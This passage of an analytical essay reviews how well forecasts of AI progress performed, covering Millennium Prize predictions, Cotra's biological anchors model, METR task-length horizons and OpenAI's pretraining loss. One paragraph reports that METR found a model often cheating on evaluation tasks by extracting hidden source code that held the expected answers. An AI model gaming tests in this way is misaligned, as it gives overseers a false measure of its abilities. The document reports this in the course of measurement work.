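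*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent probability by 2040. For 2030, the median was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A straight line between the experts' two figures reaches 50 percent in mid-2038.

The experts expected a proof sooner than that date suggests, because the question counts a problem as solved only when Clay accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Subtracting those two years puts the implied median for the proof itself at about 2036, a signed error of about plus ten years. The rule also means that the question can't resolve as "yes" before late 2028, and that a proof published after 2028 would have been too late for the 2030 deadline. The 20 percent therefore covered only proofs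 published within a little over three years, which makes the panel's forecast low but not absurd.

In late November 2025, the Metaculus page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) also showed median forecast dates for several related questions. The table combines two of them with the later Metaculus dates that Mowshowitz reports.

| Question | When forecast | Median date | Signed error |
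|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis solved | late November 2025 | December 2059 | +33 years |
| Riemann hypothesis solved | July 2026 | 2040s | at least +13 years |
| Riemann hypothesis solved | mid-November 2026 | 2035 | at least +8 years |
| Next Millennium problem solved | late November 2025 | September 2031 | +5 years |

The 33-year error is based on only 21 forecasters, and many people on Metaculus don't update their forecasts. Mowshowitz therefore assumes that the real expectation in November 2026 was somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026. If some forecasters added Clay's waiting period to their dates, their errors are a couple of years smaller. These factors can't explain most of the gap on the Riemann hypothesis.

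In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, so they thought a person was more likely to solve it. They seem to have assumed that human mathematics would continue at its usual pace and that AI might add to it.

Some forecasters expected faster progress. On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave 58 percent. This seems inconsistent with a median of September 2031 on another Metaculus question, but the two groups of forecasters were different and the questions may define a solution differently. One regular commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. With enough commenters, somebody will have made nearly any bet, so this one is little evidence about whether the proof was predictable.

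Anthropic's model, Claude, did no better than the crowd. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude estimated a 0.05 percent chance of a proof within a 40-day window and wrote that any estimate above 0.5 percent would be badly miscalibrated.

People then overcorrected. Within a week of the proof, the price on a real-money market implied a better than even chance that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5 percent. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low and the new price is an overreaction. Prices on the market also implied a 16 percent chance of a verified answer in the 37 days left of 2026. Chip engineers had made the same kind of error about memory cells.

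### Whether the path was hidden

The historical rate of solutions would have been a worse guide than the panel. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom FRI interviewed, estimated that the seven problems had been around for about a century each on average, and mathematicians had solved one. That is one solution in about 700 problem-years, which implies a chance of about 0.9 percent a year, or 4 percent over five years, of solving at least one of the remaining six. The panel's forecast of 20 percent was about five times as high, so its members must have expected AI to help considerably.

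Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, about twice the panel's median. The biggest influence on that figure was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Press reports later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. His estimate pointed to the middle of 2026, and the proof came that September, from a different company. Two mathematicians, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had also been using AI tools on closely related problems for nearly a year, according to The Pioneer. Progress toward a proof was therefore somewhat visible in advance, but mostly to insiders. Outsiders could only decide how far to believe a chief executive with an interest in sounding optimistic, a job Mayland described as being a "bullshit filter".

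Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was harder to foresee. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that this real part is always 1/2. Before 2026, mathematicians couldn't even rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

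In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new result about the zeta function, which it describes as an unintended by-product of Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair account of the available evidence, but the full proof arrived about three months later. In September OpenAI's 10,000 agents had the hypothesis on their list and didn't solve it either. The proof came within eleven weeks of that failure, so it would have been wrong to conclude from it that a proof was far off.

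The clearest public warning came in October, when an OpenAI paper showed that every zero lies within 3/8 of the middle line, so its real part is between 1/8 and 7/8. About 10^38 of the first 10^40 whole numbers are prime. Leaving aside slowly growing factors, the October result limits the error in the standard estimate of that count to about 10^35, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^20. Aaronson thinks the weaker bound already has most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. Human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October, when Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

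That gave forecasters about a month to react, and the Metaculus date moved a long way between July and November but was still nine years too late. Aaronson did better. At a dinner the evening before the announcement, someone asked him whether a proof was still several years off, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, citing the 3/8 result. He didn't name a date, but he had seen that a partial result from a fast-moving method is stronger evidence that a proof is near than the same result after a century of slow human work.

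Specialists knew which piece was missing. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, builds an auxiliary polynomial that has a zero repeated several times at every point being counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each point accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 points. Testing for repeated zeros requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes a way around this using a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, in which each link takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

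A chip roadmap would have shown the missing repetition as a red cell. Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November, so the cell would have stayed red until about six weeks before the proof was complete. A forecaster who waited for it to change colour would have had six weeks' notice at best, and only by following the right technical papers. The progress between those dates happened privately.

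The visible-path requirement doesn't fully explain the forecasting error, because no other method did well. Millennium problems had no trend line to extend, and the base rate gave a probability of a few percent. The forecasters who came closest counted general progress in AI as a path to solutions, without asking how the mathematics would go. Mayland gave 80 percent for 2040, partly because he saw a good chance that very powerful AI would exist by then and could make the problems solvable.

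### What the plan got right

DARPA set goals rather than forecasts, and never meant to judge the programme by whether it solved famous problems. No result from 2026 measures performance against the 90 percent target. A model that solves one open problem in eleven might supply nearly all the missing lemmas in an ordinary paper, or it might fail on a third of them.

The premise about method has held up less well. The systems that produced these results are language models with further training, a proof checker and, in the Navier–Stokes case, an enormous number of agents. Lean is arguably the kind of non-statistical tool the programme had in mind, and today's models may have learned to form abstractions. But DARPA called for a deliberate research effort on abstraction, and most of the October results needed only one prompt. The mathematical literature may have supplied many of the abstractions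 the models needed. According to Quanta Magazine, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's May result drew on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". A model that can combine published abstractions needs to invent fewer of its own, much as ALVINN did not need the hand-written road rules in DARPA's 1983 plan.

Quanta Magazine judged that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to need the expertise of the mathematician guiding it. In Alpöge's account, Claude worked more like the collaborator DARPA had asked for than like a system answering a single prompt.

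DARPA's strongest point was that better understanding, and not just correctness, moves mathematics forward. The Riemann proof is correct but not yet understood. Reading its 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The outline Alpöge published didn't help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

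Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewrite of the proof in about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. Six proof checkers accepted it the next day. A person could read that much code, though few people could follow it. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years before they can explain the ideas to one another.

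One of the two technologies DARPA requested in 2025 was software that translates formal proofs back into mathematics people can read. DARPA planned this translation as a step toward faster discovery. Discovery sped up without it, and mathematicians now have a verified proof of their most famous conjecture but are still trying to translate it.

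## Forecasts from computing power: the biological anchors report

The forecasters who came closest on the Millennium problems based their forecasts on general progress in AI. A compute-based forecast makes this approach quantitative. It requires an estimate of the computing power needed for a capability but no description of the finished system, so it is the clearest alternative to a roadmap.

Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI by 2010 by comparing computers with the brain. Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of comparison in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the brain at about 10^16 calculations a second and human-level AI at 2029. Kurzweil expected detailed brain scans to supply the software, so his forecast still relied on a specific engineering step. According to *Bio Anchors*, another entry in the wiki about Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong by ignoring training.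 A computer fast enough to run a mind may be far too slow to produce one, because training a neural network takes much more computation than running it.

### How much computation

Training is the main quantity for Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, or roughly 30 percent a year instead of 3. Her main formula was:

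training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of thinking. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds the model must think before its performance can be judged in training. The expression in brackets is the number of examples needed to train a model with P parameters, with K and α estimated from existing networks.

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with about 3 billion parameters and 10^11 operations a second, and a horizon of one hour. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model would need about 6.5 × 10^10 examples. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and 10^11 operations a second gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. Cotra thought this cost explained why nobody had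 trained such a model.

For transformative AI she assumed a model running at 10^16 operations a second, ten times her estimate for the human brain, with about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty, so she made three versions, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. Three other estimates, or anchors, came from biology more directly. One gave the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Another used the computation a brain performs from birth to the age of 32:

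10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10^27, partly because AI learns less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. The last anchor was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved. Tiny worms called nematodes did most of it. About 10^21 of them, each performing 10^4 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, come to 10^41 operations.

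Cotra gave each anchor a wide range around its middle value and combined the ranges with weights. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the three horizon versions together received 65 percent of the weight. Cotra also reserved about 10 percent for the possibility that even the largest anchor was too small.

### When it becomes affordable

Effective compute is the computation performed multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If new methods reach the same performance with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that the price would halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two and a half years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms would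 halve the computation needed about every two and a half years.

Together these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.4 a year. A simplified version of her model then gives a date for each anchor:

years from 2020 = log(computation needed ÷ 10^23) ÷ log(2.4)

The figure of 10^23 is roughly the computation used to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the lifetime anchor to 10^28 after ruling out amounts that companies had already tried. That is 10^5 times the computation used for GPT-3, an increase that takes about 13 years at this rate.

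| Anchor | Operations needed (middle estimate) | Year reached at 2.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 2033 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2041 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2048 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2050 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2059 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2067 |

The simplified version leaves out the surge in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the later cap on spending. These two factors push the dates in opposite directions. Her full model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

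The model would have given later dates with other forecasters' inputs. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants expected the price of computing to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to grow much more slowly than Cotra did. Hadshar judges Cotra's figures to be better, at least for the 2020s.

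### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it happening by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. The most important reason for the change was that she had come to think automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because better AI would soon follow and do the rest.

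This also shortened the horizon. In 2020 Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and that this would require training on long tasks. But writing code for AI research is close to what models already train on, and they can practise it in short pieces. She therefore put more weight on simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain.

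Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, that brings every date forward by about two and a half years. Fast progress on benchmarks such as MATH was another reason she brought her forecast forward. She suspected she was still changing it too little, because a large change would make her original forecast look less reasonable.

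One of Cotra's reasons for a later date came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that large models train most efficiently on more data than researchers had been using. She concluded that a brain-sized model would need more computation than she had thought. Commenters objected that a more efficient way of training can't make AI harder to build. The finding supports a later date only if the model has to be the size of a brain, since otherwise developers could train a smaller one on more data.

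### Which inputs were wrong

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so it is too soon to tell whether Cotra's median forecast was too early or too late, but her inputs can already be checked. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares them with growth rates that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data in 2025.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
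| Computing power of the largest training runs | about 1.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | about 2.4× | 10.7× |

Both inputs were too low, which made the forecast too late. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the simplified version reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 instead of 2050. Correcting only the algorithms gives about 2036, and correcting only the computing power gives about 2037.

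Alexander attributes the forecast's error almost entirely to algorithms, which is fair for the years up to 2025. Cotra foresaw the surge in spending, and her figures imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 operations. An estimate quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) puts GPT-4.5, from early 2025, above 10^26. Her lower growth rate for computing power matters mainly for later years. It was low partly because she assumed that training runs would not get longer.

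The algorithm estimate went wrong in two ways. First, it came mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and Alexander reports that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones. Second, Cotra slowed the measured rate further, reasoning that nobody could directly optimise for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Without this adjustment, the simplified version gives 2044, six years earlier. Solar forecasters similarly replaced a measured trend with a more cautious assumption when they put floor costs in their models. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent the least effort on the algorithm part of her model.

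The corrected rate isn't settled either. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the computation needed to match an existing model falls by much more than a factor of 3 each year. That figure may include gains from learning from the stronger model's output, which wouldn't help anyone build the strongest model. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most efficiency gains in pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training, came from innovations that help more as computing power grows. If so, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from bigger training runs, and that progress would slow if companies stopped increasing the size of those runs.

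Some critics at the time thought Cotra was too optimistic. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued that the price of computing wouldn't fall as fast as she expected, though by Alexander's account she was close. The same critic made a better point, that Cotra used a single value for each growth rate, so her final range left out the possibility that the rates were wrong. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many people now consider most likely.

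### When AI speeds up the research

Cotra's growth rates didn't depend on how good AI had become. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In Davidson's model, companies spend more on research as AI becomes more valuable, and AI takes over a growing share of that research. According to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

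Davidson also estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. That would take nearly six years if effective compute grew by a factor of 5 each year, and two years if it grew by a factor of 100. Davidson expected growth of more than 5 times a year during the transition, because AI that does 20 to 40 percent of AI research would make the research about 1.3 to 1.8 times faster. Davidson put the chance that the transition takes less than three years at about 50 percent, and less than one year at about 25 percent.

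Davidson put the chance of a substantial discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts counts at only about 6 percent. In his model, AI can go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within a year without any discontinuity.

When Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a date of about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to the new growth rates, but they moved the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a lower estimate of the computation needed, 2 × 10^32 operations instead of 10^36. Crox based this estimate on a judgement that the best AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That judgement is hard to check, and on its own it would move the date from 2040 to 2032, a larger effect than that of the measured growth rates.

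### Do the anchors constrain the answer?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers work so differently that knowing how much computation one uses is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs, and that averaging several such guesses doesn't turn them into evidence.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* develops this argument by comparing the method with everyday estimates. Someone who multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two, will usually be off by less than a factor of five, because some errors cancel. But this works only if every guess has some connection to the facts, and the number of nematodes alive over the last billion years has no obvious connection to how hard it is to build AI. The post compares Cotra to an economist whose growth forecast averages in the Second Coming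 and the arrival of aliens. The two extremes may cancel, but including them gives readers reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

The post uses the economist to answer Alexander, who had argued that the extremes make little difference because the date barely changes if the model keeps only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. The arithmetic supports this. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of ten million, but at Cotra's growth rate for effective compute their dates are only 18 years apart, 2041 and 2059. At the measured rate, the dates are 2028 and 2035, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves the date by about three years.

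That defence works only if the true requirement lies within the range of the anchors. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph gives a reason to doubt that Cotra could reliably tell whether it does. She judged how far AI designs lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, but her model needed a figure specific to the algorithms of 2020.

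Yudkowsky also expected new methods to bring AI sooner than Cotra's model implied. One reply is that the model already counts new methods as better algorithms. Alexander adds that no change big enough to break the model has happened. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees and points to reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them. Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replies that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

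The post concludes that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong. That looks correct so far on direction. But Yudkowsky declined to publish dated probabilities, so nobody can measure the size of his error as they can with Cotra's. Cotra's report also let Alexander and Crox find and replace its faulty inputs.

### The path requirement that remains

Cotra's method does not require a description of the finished system, but it does assume that the system will come from scaling up the methods of 2020. Open Philanthropy's full version of Davidson's report says that AGI comes from improving and enlarging current approaches, not from discovering new kinds of algorithm. Such a discovery would be a route to AGI that the forecast leaves out. So far this omission seems to have mattered little, because most of the progress since 2020 has come from scaling.

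The horizon was a path requirement with a larger effect on the forecast. In 2020 no model could learn a complex new skill over several hours as a person does, and Cotra assumed that developers would have to train for this ability at great expense. She dropped this requirement two years later. In the simplified version, moving from the medium horizon to the short one brings the date forward from 2050 to 2041.

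Cotra also lowered the probability of small computing requirements, using reasoning that resembles a visible-path requirement. If 10^24 or 10^25 operations were enough, she argued, some company would already have spent the money and made a fortune. A small requirement would also mean a sudden jump in economic growth, and she thought technological progress was usually continuous. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 operations and discounted amounts up to 10^27, which removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability. The argument about companies is reasonable for methods they have already tried at that scale, but much weaker for a low-compute method that nobody has thought of, since no company could have spent money on it.

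## Extending trend lines: task length and pretraining loss

Forecasting from a trend requires a record long enough to extend, but not a guess at how much computing power a mind needs, which the biological anchors report had to make. Two records in AI cover several years and many models. METR has measured the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, and OpenAI has published how well its models predict unseen text. Both quantities started improving faster, so they show how trend extension, the main rival to roadmaps, performs when progress speeds up.

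### How METR measures task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test of more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

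The curve uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so it can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

The number s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as having a 50 percent success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80 percent on tasks of 25 minutes. These figures imply an s of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

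The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The seven-month line

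In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase per year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the report also mentioned a possible speedup in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but based this on only six data points.

The seven-month rate can be tested on a later model. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes. Extending the line from there by 9.7 months gives:

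horizon in February 2026 = 92 minutes × 2^(9.7 ÷ 7) ≈ 240 minutes, or 4 hours

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts its horizon at about 12 hours. The seven-month line would have reached 12 hours in January 2027, so its signed error is about plus eleven months. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is a little loose. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, entirely above the forecast.

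The trend line predicted a wait of 21 months, but the actual wait was ten. The expert panel's forecast for a Millennium Prize problem implied a wait of about eleven years, and it took one. The two quantities are too different to compare strictly, but the trend line's error was proportionally much smaller.

Researchers revised the doubling time as more models came out. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. In early 2026, METR's figure for models released in 2025 was about three and a half months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later fit for all models since 2023 as 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. That fit followed a correction in March 2026. The table starts from o3's 92 minutes in every case.

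| Doubling time | Source | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, March 2025 | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 135 days | Greenblatt, August 2025 | 7 hours | 38 hours |
| 3.5 months | *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | 10 hours | 89 hours |
| 129 days | Metavert, 2026 | 7.5 hours | 44 hours |

Only the first two rates were available well before February 2026, and both gave forecasts that were too low. The other two benefit from hindsight.

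Cotra, who now works at METR, knew about the possible speedup when she made her forecast in January 2026. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she was guessing that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

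Time horizons soon became difficult to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. All three are above the seven-month line, which gives a little over six hours for this model, but the interval around the lowest figure, 5 to 40 hours, includes the line's value.

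Some forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 fairly convincing, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for success. On that path, models might have reached an eight-hour horizon by August. The best model then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the first measured horizon above eight hours came about half a year later. Greenblatt could see the engineering path but expected too much from it, while extending the trend line gave too low a forecast.

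### An Olympiad medal calculated afterwards

When experimental language models won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, a forum writer argued that the time horizon had made the result predictable. The calculation started from o3's horizon at 80 percent success, 20 minutes. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier, and the writer allowed another six months for the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones. With a doubling every three months, nine months of progress gives three doublings:

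20 minutes × 2 × 2 × 2 = 160 minutes

Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and gold required 83 percent of the points. A model with an 80 percent chance of completing 160-minute tasks should therefore have had a good chance of winning gold.

The answer depends on choices that the writer made after seeing the result. The three-month doubling time was a guess that mathematics would progress faster than software, where the recent doubling time was about four months. A four-month doubling time gives a horizon of 95 minutes, which barely passes. The published seven-month doubling time gives 49 minutes, or 27 if the six-month gap is also left out. METR's tasks were also mostly software, and other fields have different horizons.

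Another forum user started from a different model, a Google system that had scored about 50 percent on a similar American contest in May, and got the opposite answer. Getting from 50 to 80 percent reliability takes about two doublings, or six months at the fast rate, and only two months remained. Because the method can give either answer depending on the starting model, it is weak evidence that anyone could have known the outcome in advance.

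The writer also said that he had predicted the medal beforehand from METR's work. A forecast he made in the same discussion is a better test because it was written down before the outcome. Asked about OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, he said the same method suggested a score above 80 percent by the end of 2025. The actual score was 72.6 percent, so his forecast was too high, but it was closer than the 60 percent median in AI Digest's survey.

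### Pretraining loss

Companies measure pretraining loss, the prediction error described in the opening section, before they train a model further with methods such as reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many words. A probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39 to the average, and 0.5 contributes 0.69.

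*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports this measure for the company's models and proposes it as a shared yardstick for AI developers. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 of those models, starting with GPT-3.5. The lines meet in February 2026, after which the loss falls 7.1 times faster. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before that point and about 17 percent a year after it.

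Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest the reverse. In their usual form:

loss = floor + A × (computing power)^(−b)

The floor is the loss that comes from the part of the text nobody could predict, and A and b are constants measured in experiments. If computing power grows by the same factor each year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For example, if that part starts at 0.50 and shrinks by 10 percent a year, the loss falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and about 0.041 in the third.

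For the loss to fall seven times faster under the same scaling law, the yearly growth factor in effective compute would have to rise to about its seventh power. If effective compute had been doubling each year, it would now have to grow about 128-fold each year. Such a sudden jump is hard to believe, so either the training method changed or the earlier trend line was unusually flat.

The earlier line does look flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 from 2026. So some of the apparent progress in 2026 was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached.

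gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, develops this into an explanation. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing power that it had not been able to use well. gw offers this as the explanation to beat and doesn't claim that it is certainly true.

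That account fits both the flat line and the steep one, but AI may also have helped OpenAI's researchers. Both explanations could be true, but they lead to different forecasts. A company that is catching up will slow down once it has caught up, while one whose researchers keep getting better tools may not.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

The acceleration in loss is not a substantial discontinuity by the measure from the opening section. Nine months after the break, the two lines are about 0.10 apart. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, that gap equals about four and a half years of progress, less than half of what AI Impacts requires. The gap also built up over several models, so it is a change of slope.

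If gw is right, the measure exaggerates even this gap, because two stalled years made the old rate look slower than OpenAI's normal progress. AI Impacts' correction for stalled fields doesn't help when the stall makes up most of the trend.

The time horizon trend has also changed slope. Opus 4.6 was eleven months ahead of the line that doubles every seven months, which is far too little to count as a discontinuity. A jump of ten years on that line would multiply the time horizon by about 145,000, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill 70 working years.

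Data from other sources mostly fit a steeper slope, though some include a small jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's scores for Anthropic's models and finds that a jump with Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper fits well. METR had rejected a jump alone. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) observes that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, each only once. The trend line for the whole industry follows whichever company is ahead, so its slope can change when a faster company takes the lead.

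### How long it takes to notice

The time horizon began growing faster in 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models. METR's first report tentatively noted the change in March 2025. Five months later the evidence was still mixed, since the gain from o3 to GPT-5 implied a doubling time of about six and a half months, almost exactly the old rate. One reader took GPT-5's score as strong evidence against a scenario in which the growth rate kept rising. METR's update confirmed the faster trend in early 2026, one to two years after it began.

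That delay leads to large errors when the quantity grows exponentially. Someone who assumed a seven-month doubling time for two years, while the true doubling time was 129 days, would predict a horizon nearly five times too short.

The trend in pretraining loss changed in February 2026, and the public learned of it in November. People at OpenAI could have suspected the change as soon as two new models in a row fell below the old trend line, which is when AI Impacts' researchers would have switched to a faster trend. Outsiders had no trend line to extend, and their delay came from secrecy, which no forecasting method can remove.

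Professional AI forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project called the recent AI-driven speedup "very unexpected" in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The most optimistic member of the team had given a 50 percent chance that AI would replace a company's best human researchers before 2029. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, the whole team moved the likely date to 2027.

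Reacting sooner has a drawback. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, 2026) fitted a model in which progress would soon pass an inflection point and start to slow, to show that the same data could support very different futures. Measurements since then don't show the slowdown, but they have become too uncertain to rule one out.

### Where the measurements run out

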